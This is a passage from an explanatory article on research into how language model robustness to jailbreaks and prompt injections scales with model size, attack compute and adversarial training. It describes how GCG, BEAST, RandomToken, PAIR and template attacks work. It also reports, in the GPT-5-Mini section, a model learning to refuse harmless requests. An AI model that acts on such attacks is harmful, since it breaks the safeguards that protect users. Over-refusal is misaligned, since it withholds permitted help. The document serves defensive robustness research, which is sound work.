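# FAR.AI's study of how language model robustness scales with model size and compute

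## The question and how the study measures robustness

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine learning model keeps giving the right output when an adversary alters its input. Chatbots and other language models have had poor robustness from the start. Users get them to break their safety rules with specially worded prompts (jailbreaks), and outsiders put instructions in web pages or emails that an AI assistant later reads and follows (prompt injections).

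Language models also tend to get better as developers make them larger. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and coauthors showed that a language model's parameter count, training set size and training compute accurately predict its performance, a kind of relationship researchers call a scaling law. If robustness also followed a scaling law, models might become more robust simply by growing, or researchers could at least predict how robustness would change with size.

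Between 2023 and 2025, a team at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, studied how language model robustness changes when models grow, when attackers use more compute and when defenders do. Their main paper, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025), found that size alone did not reliably improve robustness. In a 2024 talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, co-author Adam Gleave of FAR.AI explained that some model will eventually be capable enough to cause serious large-scale harm. He wanted to know whether the first such models would still be "stupid enough to fall prey to these relatively simple jailbreaks".

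Nikolaus Howe started the project in June 2023. In July 2024 the team published a blog post, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), and a short paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*. The blog post covered one model family, four tasks and two attacks. The team revised the paper in October 2024 and February 2025, and the ICML version dates from June 2025. By then the study had added a second model family, two more classification tasks, a third attack and a first test on models that write free text. Some of its conclusions also changed between versions.

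### Why the answer was unclear in 2024

Most of the evidence on robustness and scale came from image classifiers. There the adversary changes each pixel slightly, and the standard defense is adversarial training: repeatedly attacking a model and training it on the attacked examples with their correct labels. Larger image models did come out more robust, as the workshop paper by Howe and colleagues noted. The gains were small, though. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then fitted a curve to the best accuracy under attack at each level of compute:

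$$\text{accuracy} = C \times (\text{FLOPs})^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.01$$

FLOPs are floating-point operations, the usual unit of compute. With an exponent of 0.01, using ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.02, which would raise an accuracy of 70% to just under 72%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used compute more efficiently and set a record of 74% on the same photographs. Their scaling laws predicted that this figure would rise slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. Humans also level off near 90%, because in about a tenth of cases the attack changes the picture so much that the original label no longer fits. Both studies used adversarially trained models,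 so they provide little evidence about the effect of size alone. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which studied models that take both images and text, found that extra compute at the time of answering can improve results on clean data without improving them under attack. The extra compute did help under attack when training had prepared the model to enforce its security instructions.

Earlier work on Go was more discouraging, because it showed that a superhuman system can still lose to a much weaker player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to exploit KataGo, which plays far above the best humans. The programs won more than 97% of their games against it. They did not play Go well, but they lured KataGo into blunders with a strategy simple enough for human experts to copy without a computer's help. KataGo remained vulnerable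 even after adversarial training against the strategy.

For language models, there was one substantial comparison across sizes. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers to provoke AI assistants into bad behavior and collected 38,961 attempts. The assistants came in four types and three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). Among those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers people prefer, larger models were harder to attack. The other three types showed a flat trend.

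The measurement behind this result is shaky, although the result looks mildly encouraging for scale. The trend for RLHF models appears in a harmlessness score that another AI model assigned, and RLHF had explicitly trained the assistants to maximize that kind of score. Ganguli and colleagues saw no clear trend with size in the crowdworkers' ratings of their own success. People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Agreement among four raters was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The trend also rests on only three model sizes, which is very few for establishing one.

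It wasn't obvious whether larger models would be more or less robust. Howe and colleagues pointed out in the blog post that some things get worse with scale. For example, larger models had given more wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions. Gleave suggested that the effect of scale might depend on the attack. Jailbreaks that work like social engineering, by getting the model to adopt a persona, could become more effective as models learn more spurious patterns from their data. But Gleave thought that enough adversarial training should be able to fix vulnerability to strings of odd tokens at the end of a prompt. The study tests this second kind of attack, which is probably easier to defend against.

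### Models and tasks

The study's main model family is Pythia, a set of open models that the research group EleutherAI built for studying scale. Its ten sizes share a similar architecture, the same training procedure and the same data, about 300 billion tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), so any difference between them is probably due to size or chance. Pythia models are small and not very good. Gleave said in the talk that "Pythia sucks," but defended the choice for its wide range of sizes. The other family is Alibaba's more capable Qwen2.5, which the team used in sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

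To turn each text generator into a classifier, the team replaced its last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a small one that chooses between two labels. The new layer has fewer parameters, so the paper lists the Pythia classifiers at 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, although the original models are named 14M to 12B. The team then finetuned each model on 20,000 clean examples of a task. A model with no training beyond this is undefended. For most results, the team reported the median over at least three random seeds.

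| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | whether an email is spam | above 85% |
| IMDB | whether a film review is positive or negative | above 85% |
| PasswordMatch | whether a user's password matches the system's | above 85% |
| WordLength | which of two words is longer | above 85% |
| Helpful | in which of two conversations the AI assistant is more helpful | below 75% |
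| Harmless | in which of two conversations the AI assistant is more harmless | below 75% |

Howe wrote PasswordMatch and WordLength for the project. Both tasks are artificial, but their correct answers are not open to dispute. The seventh task, StrongREJECT, is a public benchmark of harmful requests, to which Qwen2.5 models write replies instead of picking labels.

Six of the study's seven tasks are classification, although most people worry about chatbot jailbreaks. Classification is easier to score because a label is either right or wrong, while deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful enough to count takes judgment, a problem Ganguli and colleagues ran into. Classifiers also have security uses. For example, a model that does well on the Harmless task could screen a chatbot's replies before a user sees them. But a classifier here has only two possible outputs, so the results may not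 carry over to a system that can write anything. Howe and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

### What counts as a successful attack

The threat model, meaning what the attacker is allowed to do, is narrow. In most experiments the attacker can only add ten tokens to the end of the input. This adversarial suffix has the advantage of not changing the correct answer. A spam email is still spam with ten strange tokens after it, whereas some of the attacked photographs in the CIFAR-10 work no longer looked like what they were labeled as. For PasswordMatch and WordLength, the prompt also includes an instruction to ignore anything after the last relevant word. The argument that the correct answer stays the same is a little weaker for Helpful and Harmless, because the suffix comes directly after the second conversation and could be read as part of it.

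Real attackers can also rephrase the whole prompt, swap in synonyms or have another language model write the attack. The blog post left all of these to future work.

The study measures an attack's damage by the attack success rate, which is the share of examples the model classified correctly before the attack that it gets wrong afterward. Suppose a model classifies 490 of 500 emails correctly. The attacker then adds a suffix to each of those 490, and the model gets 49 of them wrong. The attack success rate is 49/490, or 10%. The calculation excludes the ten emails the model misclassified before the attack.

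Excluding examples that a model already gets wrong matters most on the hard tasks. A model with 70% accuracy on Harmless makes 150 mistakes on 500 examples before any attack, so counting all errors would give even an ineffective attack a 30% success rate. It would also make larger models look more robust than they are, since they usually make fewer errors on clean data. The drawback of excluding these examples is that two models may be attacked on slightly different sets, because each is attacked only on the examples it classified correctly.

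### The attacks

All three attacks search for a suffix that makes the model err. They differ in how they search and in the information about the model they require.

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is the strongest of the attacks and the study's main tool. It uses the model's gradients, which indicate how the output would shift if a given token changed, to shortlist replacement tokens. It then tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, which are available to outsiders for open models like Pythia and Qwen2.5 but not for most commercial systems.

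BEAST builds a suffix token by token using beam search, keeping a handful of the most promising partial suffixes at each step and extending those. It needs the model's output scores but no gradients. In the original version, the target model also generates the candidate tokens, which keeps the suffix fairly natural and helps it get past filters that detect gibberish. A classifier can't generate text, so the team used a small language model from the same family to generate the candidates. They also ran BEAST at lower settings than its inventors did, which made it faster but weaker.

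RandomToken, the baseline attack, tries random suffixes until one works or the budget runs out. The only feedback it needs is whether the model's answer is wrong. Gleave called it "really stupid" but said it works surprisingly well on some models.

Each attack proceeds in steps, so an attacker can use more compute by running more steps. For GCG and RandomToken, each step is an iteration, and the team could gradually raise the number of iterations and see how the attack success rate changed.

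### Counting compute

One iteration against a large model costs far more than one against a small model. To compare them the study needs a common unit, and the derivation is short. Let *N* be the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens the model processes. A standard approximation puts the cost of a forward pass, in which the model computes its output, at

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2ND$$

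and the cost of a backward pass, which computes gradients, at 4*ND*. Training involves both:

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND$$

Pretraining, the initial training on general text, used 300 billion tokens for every Pythia model. Pretraining a model with *N* parameters therefore took about 6 × 300 billion × *N*, or 1.8 × 10¹² × *N*, FLOPs.

Now take an attack. In each iteration GCG makes one forward and one backward pass to get gradients, and in this study it then tries 128 candidates with a forward pass each. On an email of 200 tokens that adds up to (6 + 128 × 2) × 200 × *N*, or about 52,000 × *N* FLOPs, if one ignores shortcuts such as caching the part of the prompt that stays the same. Dividing by the cost of pretraining removes *N*:

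$$\frac{52{,}000 \times N}{1.8\times10^{12} \times N} \approx 2.9\times10^{-8}$$

Ten attack iterations take about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of a model's pretraining compute, whatever its size. That is about 4 × 10¹² FLOPs for the smallest Pythia classifier and 6 × 10¹⁵ for the largest, about 1,500 times as much. Howe and colleagues mostly plot attack compute as a share of pretraining compute, so that equal numbers of iterations line up across Pythia sizes. A bug sometimes undercounted the FLOPs of attacks on the 11.6-billion-parameter model, so they rescaled its figures for Spam so that its shares of pretraining compute matched those of the other models.

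The team also measured defense in compute. For each round of adversarial training, they counted the forward and backward passes used to train the model and to search for attacked examples to train on.

The cancellation depends on every model having been trained on the same number of tokens, but many developers train larger models on more data. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much compute to pretrain, while an attack iteration against it takes only ten times as much. The same number of iterations then amounts to a tenth as large a fraction of pretraining compute. Two models that were each broken after 50 iterations would appear at different points on the plot, and the larger one would look easier to break.

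Qwen2.5 has a milder version of this problem, in the opposite direction. Its developers had not published how many tokens each model size was trained on, so the team estimated 18 trillion for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 10.5 trillion for each of the larger ones. By those estimates, a given number of iterations against the smallest model uses a share of its pretraining compute that is only about 58% as large as the share for any of the others.

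## Model size and attack compute before adversarial training

Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but equally or less robust on others. The benefit of size was clearest on IMDB, where the GCG attack almost always worked against the smallest Pythia classifier (7.6 million parameters) but succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest (11.6 billion). On Spam, however, a 54-fold increase in size, from 123.7 million to 6.7 billion parameters, made models easier to attack. Size made no difference on WordLength, and the results for Qwen2.5 classifiers were mixed.

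Larger models were not always more robust on tasks where they had higher clean accuracy. IMDB and Spam are consistent with a link between the two. In the 2024 workshop paper, accuracy on clean film reviews rose from 87.5% for the smallest model to 98% for the largest, whereas on Spam even the smallest model was already at 98.5%. On WordLength, however, clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 97.6%, and larger models still weren't more robust.

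These attack success rates depend on how long the attack runs. GCG ran for ten iterations on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch but only two on WordLength, Helpful and Harmless, so the rates can be compared across model sizes within a task, but not across tasks. A longer attack can also eliminate a model's apparent advantage. In the workshop paper, GCG with 30 iterations succeeded nearly every time against undefended models of up to 909 million parameters.

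### How much is chance

Some of the unevenness across sizes is due to chance. In 2024, Howe and colleagues varied the pretraining checkpoint (a copy of the model saved late in pretraining) and the random seed that sets the starting weights of the new classification layer. Both changed robustness a lot, and the checkpoint mattered more. They concluded that such factors, together with the randomness of the attack, can outweigh a twofold and sometimes a tenfold change in model size.

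This effect is surprisingly large given how similar the checkpoints were. Those in the blog post all came from the last 3% of pretraining. The team's explanation is that training can end in many different solutions (local minima) that do about equally well on clean data. Only some of these also hold up under attack, and training on clean data doesn't favor them. Howe and colleagues think a model's size has little effect on which kind it reaches.

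FAR.AI ran the checkpoint test only on models of up to about a billion parameters. The smaller models varied less, but probably only because GCG attacks succeeded against nearly all of them, which left little room for variation.

EleutherAI trained each Pythia size only once, so the study's repeated runs with different finetuning seeds miss the variation from pretraining, which is probably larger. The ranges on the study's plots are therefore too narrow, and a reversal like the one on Spam could come from one or two unlucky pretraining runs. Luck is a less convincing explanation for IMDB, where the attack success rate fell from almost 100% to under 20% over ten sizes.

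### Models with safety training

Model size had a much steadier effect on StrongREJECT, the benchmark of harmful requests. The team used the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had trained to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. Larger models refused more often both before and after a GCG attack.

Howe and colleagues attribute the steadier trend to this safety training. The classifiers were trained only on clean examples of their task, but the Instruct models had some training in what to refuse, and larger models seem to benefit more from such training. If that is right, the StrongREJECT result belongs with the study's results on adversarial training and isn't evidence that size helps by itself.

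Some of the trend may also reflect how well the models learned to refuse harmful requests in the first place. Before any attack, the smallest Instruct model refused only 55.6% of them, compared with 98.1% for the largest, and only models with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90%. The attack success rate excludes requests that a model answered before the attack, but a model that answered so many was probably close to answering many of the others too.

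### What more attack compute buys

The effect of attack compute was much more regular than the effect of size. For each model, the relationship between compute and success rate was close to a straight line when the team used logarithms on both axes and replaced the success rate *p* with its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*):

$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,\log_{10}k + b$$

Here *k* is the attack's compute, *a* is the slope and *b* sets the starting level. Solving for *p* gives

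$$p = \frac{10^{b}k^{a}}{1+10^{b}k^{a}}$$

While attacks rarely succeed, 10ᵇ*k*ᵃ is small and the denominator is close to 1, so

$$p \approx 10^{b}k^{a}$$

When the attack's success rate *p* is low, it follows a power law in compute *k*, so multiplying compute by some factor multiplies the success rate by that factor to the power *a*. When *p* is close to 1, the failure rate follows a power law instead, with 1 − *p* ≈ 10⁻ᵇ*k*⁻ᵃ.

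If *a* = 0.5 and an attack works 1% of the time, its odds of success are 1 to 99. A hundred times as much compute multiplies the odds by 100^0.5, or 10, giving odds of 10 to 99 and a success rate of 10/109, or about 9%. Another hundredfold increase brings the rate to about 50%, and a third brings it to about 91%. At this slope an attacker needs a lot of compute, but more compute keeps helping as long as the line stays straight, which may not hold far beyond the budgets that the team tried.

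The slope can be as low as 0.5 because some emails are much easier to attack than others. If every random suffix had the same small chance of fooling the model on any email, doubling the number of tries would about double the success rate, giving a slope of 1. But when difficulty varies, attacks succeed on the easy emails early and later tries go mostly to the hard ones, so the slope over the whole dataset can be much lower.

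Slopes also avoid one of the difficulties with measuring attacks as a share of pretraining compute. Dividing *k* by a model's pretraining compute subtracts a constant from log *k*, which changes *b* but leaves *a* the same. If larger models have flatter slopes, an attacker gets less out of each doubling of compute against them, whichever unit one uses. This is how the slopes changed as models grew:

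| Attack and model family | Spam | IMDB | Helpful | Harmless | PasswordMatch | WordLength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Pythia | flatter | flatter | flatter | flatter | little change | little change |
| RandomToken, Pythia | flatter | flatter | flatter | flatter | mostly flatter | steeper |
| BEAST, Pythia | steeper | – | – | flatter | – | – |
| GCG, Qwen2.5 | flatter | – | – | unclear | – | – |
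| BEAST, Qwen2.5 | steeper | – | – | flatter | – | – |

Slopes got flatter as models grew in 12 of the 18 cases, so larger models tend to hold up better as the attacker uses more compute. On Spam, however, larger models in both families had flatter slopes against GCG but steeper ones against BEAST. For GCG against Qwen2.5 on Harmless, the larger models' curves looked better, but the line Howe and colleagues fitted to the slopes showed the opposite trend. They warned that such fits can be misleading.

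### Evidence from 2026

Newer studies mostly use jailbreaks to test chat models, which have had safety training. Their results therefore reflect the combined effect of size and safety training more than the effect of size alone.

*Risk Under Pressure* is the closest to the FAR.AI study in method, since Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) also measured attacks in FLOPs. They attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 Instruct with 200 harmful requests, allowed up to ten steps per request, and had another language model judge each reply. They calculated how much compute an attacker uses on average by the time half the requests have produced a harmful reply. Besides GCG, they used PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, and a low-compute attack that puts the request into stock templates such as role play. The table gives compute in TFLOPs (10¹² FLOPs) and success rates within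 ten steps as percentages.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

Reaching a 50% success rate against the 7B model took 20 times as much compute as against the 0.5B model with GCG, a gradient attack, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. The ratios were almost the same (19.8 and 2.7) on a second benchmark, although it shares some requests with the first. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against gradient attacks that need a lot of compute, but poorly against attacks that need little.

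But most of the twentyfold increase in compute comes from running a larger model. The 7B model has about 14 times as many parameters, and GCG uses most of its compute to run the target, so each step takes up to 14 times as much compute. Dividing 20 by 14 suggests that the attacker needed perhaps 1.4 times as many steps. The true figure may be somewhat higher because the totals also include the judge, which uses about the same amount of compute for both targets.

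The same division doesn't work for templates. Each template attempt takes one reply from the target and one call to the judge, which has 8 billion parameters whatever the target's size. A reply from the 0.5B model takes about 0.3 TFLOPs, so most of the 8.2 TFLOPs used to attack it must have gone to the judge. The compute per attempt therefore rises far less than 14-fold between the two models, and some of the 2.8-fold increase in total compute comes from needing more attempts.

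The success rates within ten steps avoid this accounting problem. Increasing model size from 0.5B to 7B lowered GCG's success rate from 99% to 73%, but the templates' rate only from 99% to 94% and PAIR's from 99% to 97%. Size therefore seems to help more against GCG, though the contrast between 20 and 2.8 exaggerates the difference. GCG's lower success rate matters little to an attacker who can choose another method.

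Training made a bigger difference than size in some of the same experiments. Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, at four stages of its training. Template attacks needed 9.2 TFLOPs to break it half the time before any instruction training and 52.4 after the first stage, a 5.7-fold increase with no change in size. Two later stages lowered this to 25.7. Safety training can also make one attack less successful and another more so. Extra safety training for Qwen3-4B cut PAIR's success from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used natural-language attacks, which look nothing like GCG's suffixes.

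In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), attack success fell steeply with model size, but wrapping the requests was about as effective against large models as against small ones when measured in log-odds. Most of the large models failed on only 1.8% to 3.4% of plain requests. Wrapping raised the log-odds of success by between 1.7 and 2.9 (in natural logarithms) for all twelve models, with at most weak evidence of a bigger shift for small ones. A shift of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which would take a model from 2.5% to 16%, or from 30% to 76%. The second increase is much larger in percentage points, but the odds are multiplied by the same amount.

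Other comparisons found no steady improvement with size. In *JailBound* (2026), a mid-sized model was more vulnerable than both smaller and larger ones in each of three families: the 14B model in Qwen2.5, the 9B model in Qwen3.5 and the 12B model in Gemma. The Qwen2.5 result makes it harder to generalize from FAR.AI's StrongREJECT tests, where the 14B model was the largest Qwen2.5 model tested and refused the most after GCG attacks.

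In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) compared seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models, but the rank correlation between size and attack success (−0.64) was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). This is weak evidence either way, because a correlation across only seven models has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the models came from five developers with different training methods. A 7B model from Mistral gave at least partly harmful replies to 62% of the prompts, twice the rate of a 3B model from Meta. The harm ratings are also doubtful, because they came from Phi-4, the largest of the seven models tested, and a human labeler's preliminary check found much lower rates of harm.

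Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, are closer to the FAR.AI classifiers because it is clear when an attack has worked. Either a bad answer scores higher than a good one, or irrelevant text raises an answer's score. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that, as far as they knew, had no adversarial training. The 3B model was generally the most robust. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer raised its score more often in larger models.

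## Adversarial training at different model sizes

Adversarial training improves robustness using much less compute than increasing model size. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, October 2024 version) compared the two. On IMDB, the task where size helped most, increasing pretraining compute by 3,000% cut the success rate of the GCG attack from 99% to 15%. Adversarial training produced a bigger drop, from 95% to 2%, and took less than 2% of pretraining compute.

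### The procedure

The team changed its training procedure between versions. In the final one (June 2025), training starts from a finetuned classifier and an empty pool of attacked examples. Each round has four steps:

1. Run GCG on 200 examples from the clean training set and add the results to the pool, with their correct labels.
2. Put together a training set of 1,000 examples, some from the pool and the rest clean.
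3. Train the model on this set once.
4. Save a copy of the model for testing.

The number of attacked examples in the training set starts at 200 and rises by 200 each round until the fourth, then stays at 800. By the fifth round, the pool of attacked examples holds more than 800, so the team favors recent examples and those with a high loss, which the model still gets badly wrong. The team ranks the pool by recency and by loss, then averages the two ranks. An example's chance of selection halves about every 140 places down the combined ranking.

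As a model becomes more robust, an attack of fixed strength rarely works on it and leaves it with few mistakes to learn from. The team therefore makes GCG stronger as training goes on. In round *r* out of *R*, the number of iterations is

$$k = 8 + 56\,\frac{r}{R}$$

so the attack ends at 64 iterations. Most of the work in a round goes into this search. Even at 8 iterations, GCG computes gradients 1,600 times for its 200 examples, compared with 1,000 times in the training step, and that leaves out all the candidate suffixes it tries.

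The team varied the number of rounds with model size to use similar amounts of compute on each model. A model with a billion parameters got 8 rounds. Smaller models got proportionally more, up to 60, and larger ones got fewer, down to 5.

Together, these two schedules make it hard to compare models after the same number of rounds. After five rounds, the largest model has trained against 64-iteration attacks, while the smallest has only reached about 13 iterations. The final tests, however, are the same for every model. They run GCG for 128 iterations, twice as many as the strongest attack in training, on 500 separate examples.

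### Fewer rounds but more compute

Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved. On the Spam task, adversarial training that used only 0.001% of pretraining compute reduced the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%.

Larger models were more sample efficient, since they needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness. In the October 2024 results for Spam, after five rounds, a 12-iteration GCG attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model and at most 1% of the time against the three largest. But larger models were less compute efficient, because the compute for each round is proportional to the number of parameters. If a model ten times as large needs half as many rounds, it still uses five times as many FLOPs.

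The kind of efficiency that matters depends on which resource is scarce. Howe and colleagues pointed out in July 2024 that larger models have a big advantage when people have to write the attacks, because examples are then the scarce resource.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured both effects using the study's public data. Canale registered the method before looking at any outcomes. The data cover eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two runs per size on Spam, the main task. For each run, Canale added up the compute used for training and for finding attacks, up to the point where GCG succeeded at most 10% of the time. The model also had to stay below that level at the next test and keep its clean accuracy within two percentage points of its starting value.

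All 16 runs got there. With *N* as the number of parameters, the fitted relationships were

$$\text{defense compute} \propto N^{0.60}, \qquad \text{training examples} \propto N^{-0.42}$$

The 95% intervals were 0.42 to 0.78 for the compute exponent and −0.52 to −0.31 for the examples exponent. A model ten times as large needs 10^0.60, or about 4, times as much compute, but only 10^−0.42, or about 0.38, times as many examples. Pretraining a Pythia model ten times as large takes ten times as much compute, so defense compute as a share of pretraining compute falls to about 0.4 times what it was. Over the whole range of sizes, that share fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

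Canale found exponents below 1 on the other three tasks too:

| Task | Compute exponent | 95% interval | Compute for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

For WordLength, the interval was too wide for Canale's stricter test, which allows for having run several analyses at once.

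The main problem is that the training recipe varied with model size. Small models were trained against strong attacks later, which probably made them seem to need more compute to defend and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but their estimated exponent is 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the question. In the July 2024 experiments, every size had the same number of rounds and the same attack strength, and larger models still learned faster per round, so the recipe is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

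The share of pretraining compute needed could also fall because larger models are already harder to attack before adversarial training, not because they learn better from it. They would then have less far to go to reach 10%, and Canale's calculation includes that head start.

Extending the line to much larger models is also risky. In the Spam data, the exponent may rise with size, though the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.06). Canale saw a clearer rise in a separate experiment that used one recipe for Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. That experiment measured the compute needed to train models to stop giving risky answers to questions about, for example, seeking power, and didn't involve adversarial attacks. The exponent was 0.48 over all sizes but 0.71 for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

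### Protection against attacks not used in training

Defenders can't train on every attack, so the study also tested robustness transfer, which is protection against attacks not used in training. Training with GCG protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack. A model's protection depended on how robust it had become to GCG, and size made no further difference.

Attacks were harder to defend against when the adversarial string was moved. In training, the string always came at the end of the input, but in one test Howe and colleagues inserted it 90% of the way through, so about 20 ordinary tokens would follow it in a 200-token email. Large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters could defend against the attack in its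 new position on Spam but not on Harmless.

No model size was reliably protected when the string came at the very start. The team ran this test with only one seed, because changing the start of a prompt prevents the attack from reusing earlier computation and makes it much slower. Still, the failure makes sense. These models read from left to right, so only a string placed before the email can change how they process the email itself. Training only on suffixes doesn't expose a model to that kind of interference.

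Training on RandomToken, a weak attack, gave little protection against GCG, a strong one. It cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and the drop was smaller for large models. In Canale's reanalysis, GCG's success rate never fell to 10% for any model trained this way. The lowest rates on the four tasks were between 15% and 35%.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

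Two of these findings differ from what the team reported in July 2024. In those earlier results, RandomToken training seemed to improve robustness to GCG attacks only in models above about 100 million parameters, and larger models seemed to level off at a higher robustness than small ones. In the 2025 paper, small models gained more from RandomToken training, and larger models kept any initial lead but did not widen it.

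The experiments differed in several ways:

| | July 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Pythia model | about 1 billion parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
| Rounds of GCG training | 10 or 30 at every size | 60 for the smallest, 5 for the largest |
| Rounds of RandomToken training | 10 or 30 at every size | 250 for the smallest, 5 for the largest |
| GCG iterations in training | 10 | rising from 8 to 64 |
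| Training set | 2,000 clean examples plus 200 more attacked ones each round | 1,000 examples, up to 80% attacked |
| GCG iterations in testing | 10 or 30 | 128 |

For RandomToken, the extra rounds could explain why small models started to benefit. Small models had ten rounds in the 2024 transfer test and up to 250 in 2025, which may have given them time to learn what larger models learned quickly. Extra rounds can't explain why larger models lost their advantage, because a billion-parameter model had 8 rounds in 2025, slightly fewer than before. The stronger test is a more plausible explanation, since protection that holds for 10 iterations of GCG may fail at 128.

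The team has offered opposing explanations. In 2024, Howe and colleagues suggested that large models had learned an abstract rule, such as ignoring odd tokens at the end, which small models couldn't grasp. In 2025, they suspected that small models relied on simple cues, so just seeing strange suffixes helped them, while large models needed more sophisticated attacks to learn from. Both explanations are guesses made after seeing the results, and differences in setup may be enough to explain why the results differed.

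The 2024 blog post warned that small models might become as robust as larger ones if they trained for many more rounds, and the 2025 schedule gave them those rounds. In 2024, models that used the same share of their pretraining compute completed the same number of rounds, because every size faced the same attack. In 2025, attacks on the smallest model strengthened more slowly, so it could complete roughly 14 rounds with the share that the largest model used in five. This would help small models match the robustness of larger ones.

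The switch from fixed to rising attack strength probably can't explain the change by itself. A fixed attack stops finding mistakes soonest in the most robust models, so it should have held larger models back in 2024, but they pulled ahead that year. Luck in pretraining doesn't explain the change either, because both versions used the same pretrained Pythia models. The addition of larger models doesn't explain it, because the small models' results also changed.

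The October 2024 version had reported yet another pattern, in which adversarial training narrowed the robustness gap between small and large models. The finding that larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training is much more consistent across all the versions than any claim about how robust they end up.

### Adversarial training of GPT-5-Mini

Pythia classifiers are very different from the models people use, but OpenAI has tried a similar method on one of its commercial models. In *IH-Challenge* (March 2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy, a rule for which instructions take priority when they conflict. System instructions come first, then the app developer's, then the user's, and finally any in tool outputs, such as web pages. Many jailbreaks and prompt injections work by getting a model to break this order.

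Each training task has a high-priority instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and an empty slot for a lower-priority message. A second language model without safety guardrails fills the slot by writing an attack, testing it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revising it based on the result, up to a fixed number of tries. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final attack several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that obey the high-priority instruction. A short program determines unambiguously whether each attack succeeded.

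As in the FAR.AI study, the model trains on attacks aimed at its current weaknesses. The attacker never changes, but its attacks get harder because they have to work on an improving model. One difference is that GPT-5-Mini can also refuse to answer, so it could keep every secret by refusing every request. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that only look forbidden, and counted refusals of these as failures. Without them, the model refused harmless requests much more often.

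Training raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model did better against kinds of attack it hadn't trained on, including fake system messages and attacks written by people. It also improved on different tasks. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on an internal test of prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on a public one. The model didn't improve at handling conflicts between system and developer instructions, scoring 86% before and after training.

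This is broader transfer than the Pythia classifiers showed, but the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. GPT-5-Mini was trained on many kinds of tasks and on attacks in ordinary language, while the classifiers were trained only on ten-token suffixes, and OpenAI ran the training on only one model. After the training, GPT-5-Mini's scores on science and math questions held steady, but its win rate on typical chat requests against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

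Attackers who could adapt still sometimes succeeded. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack the models and offered bounties for successful attacks. The attackers' success rate per assignment fell from 36.2% against the original GPT-5-Mini to 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts on each assignment (52 on average, up from 33). The team also froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-5 to attack it. This attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate kept rising as it trained. A monitor that checked the model's answers slowed the attacker's progress.

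## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from compute

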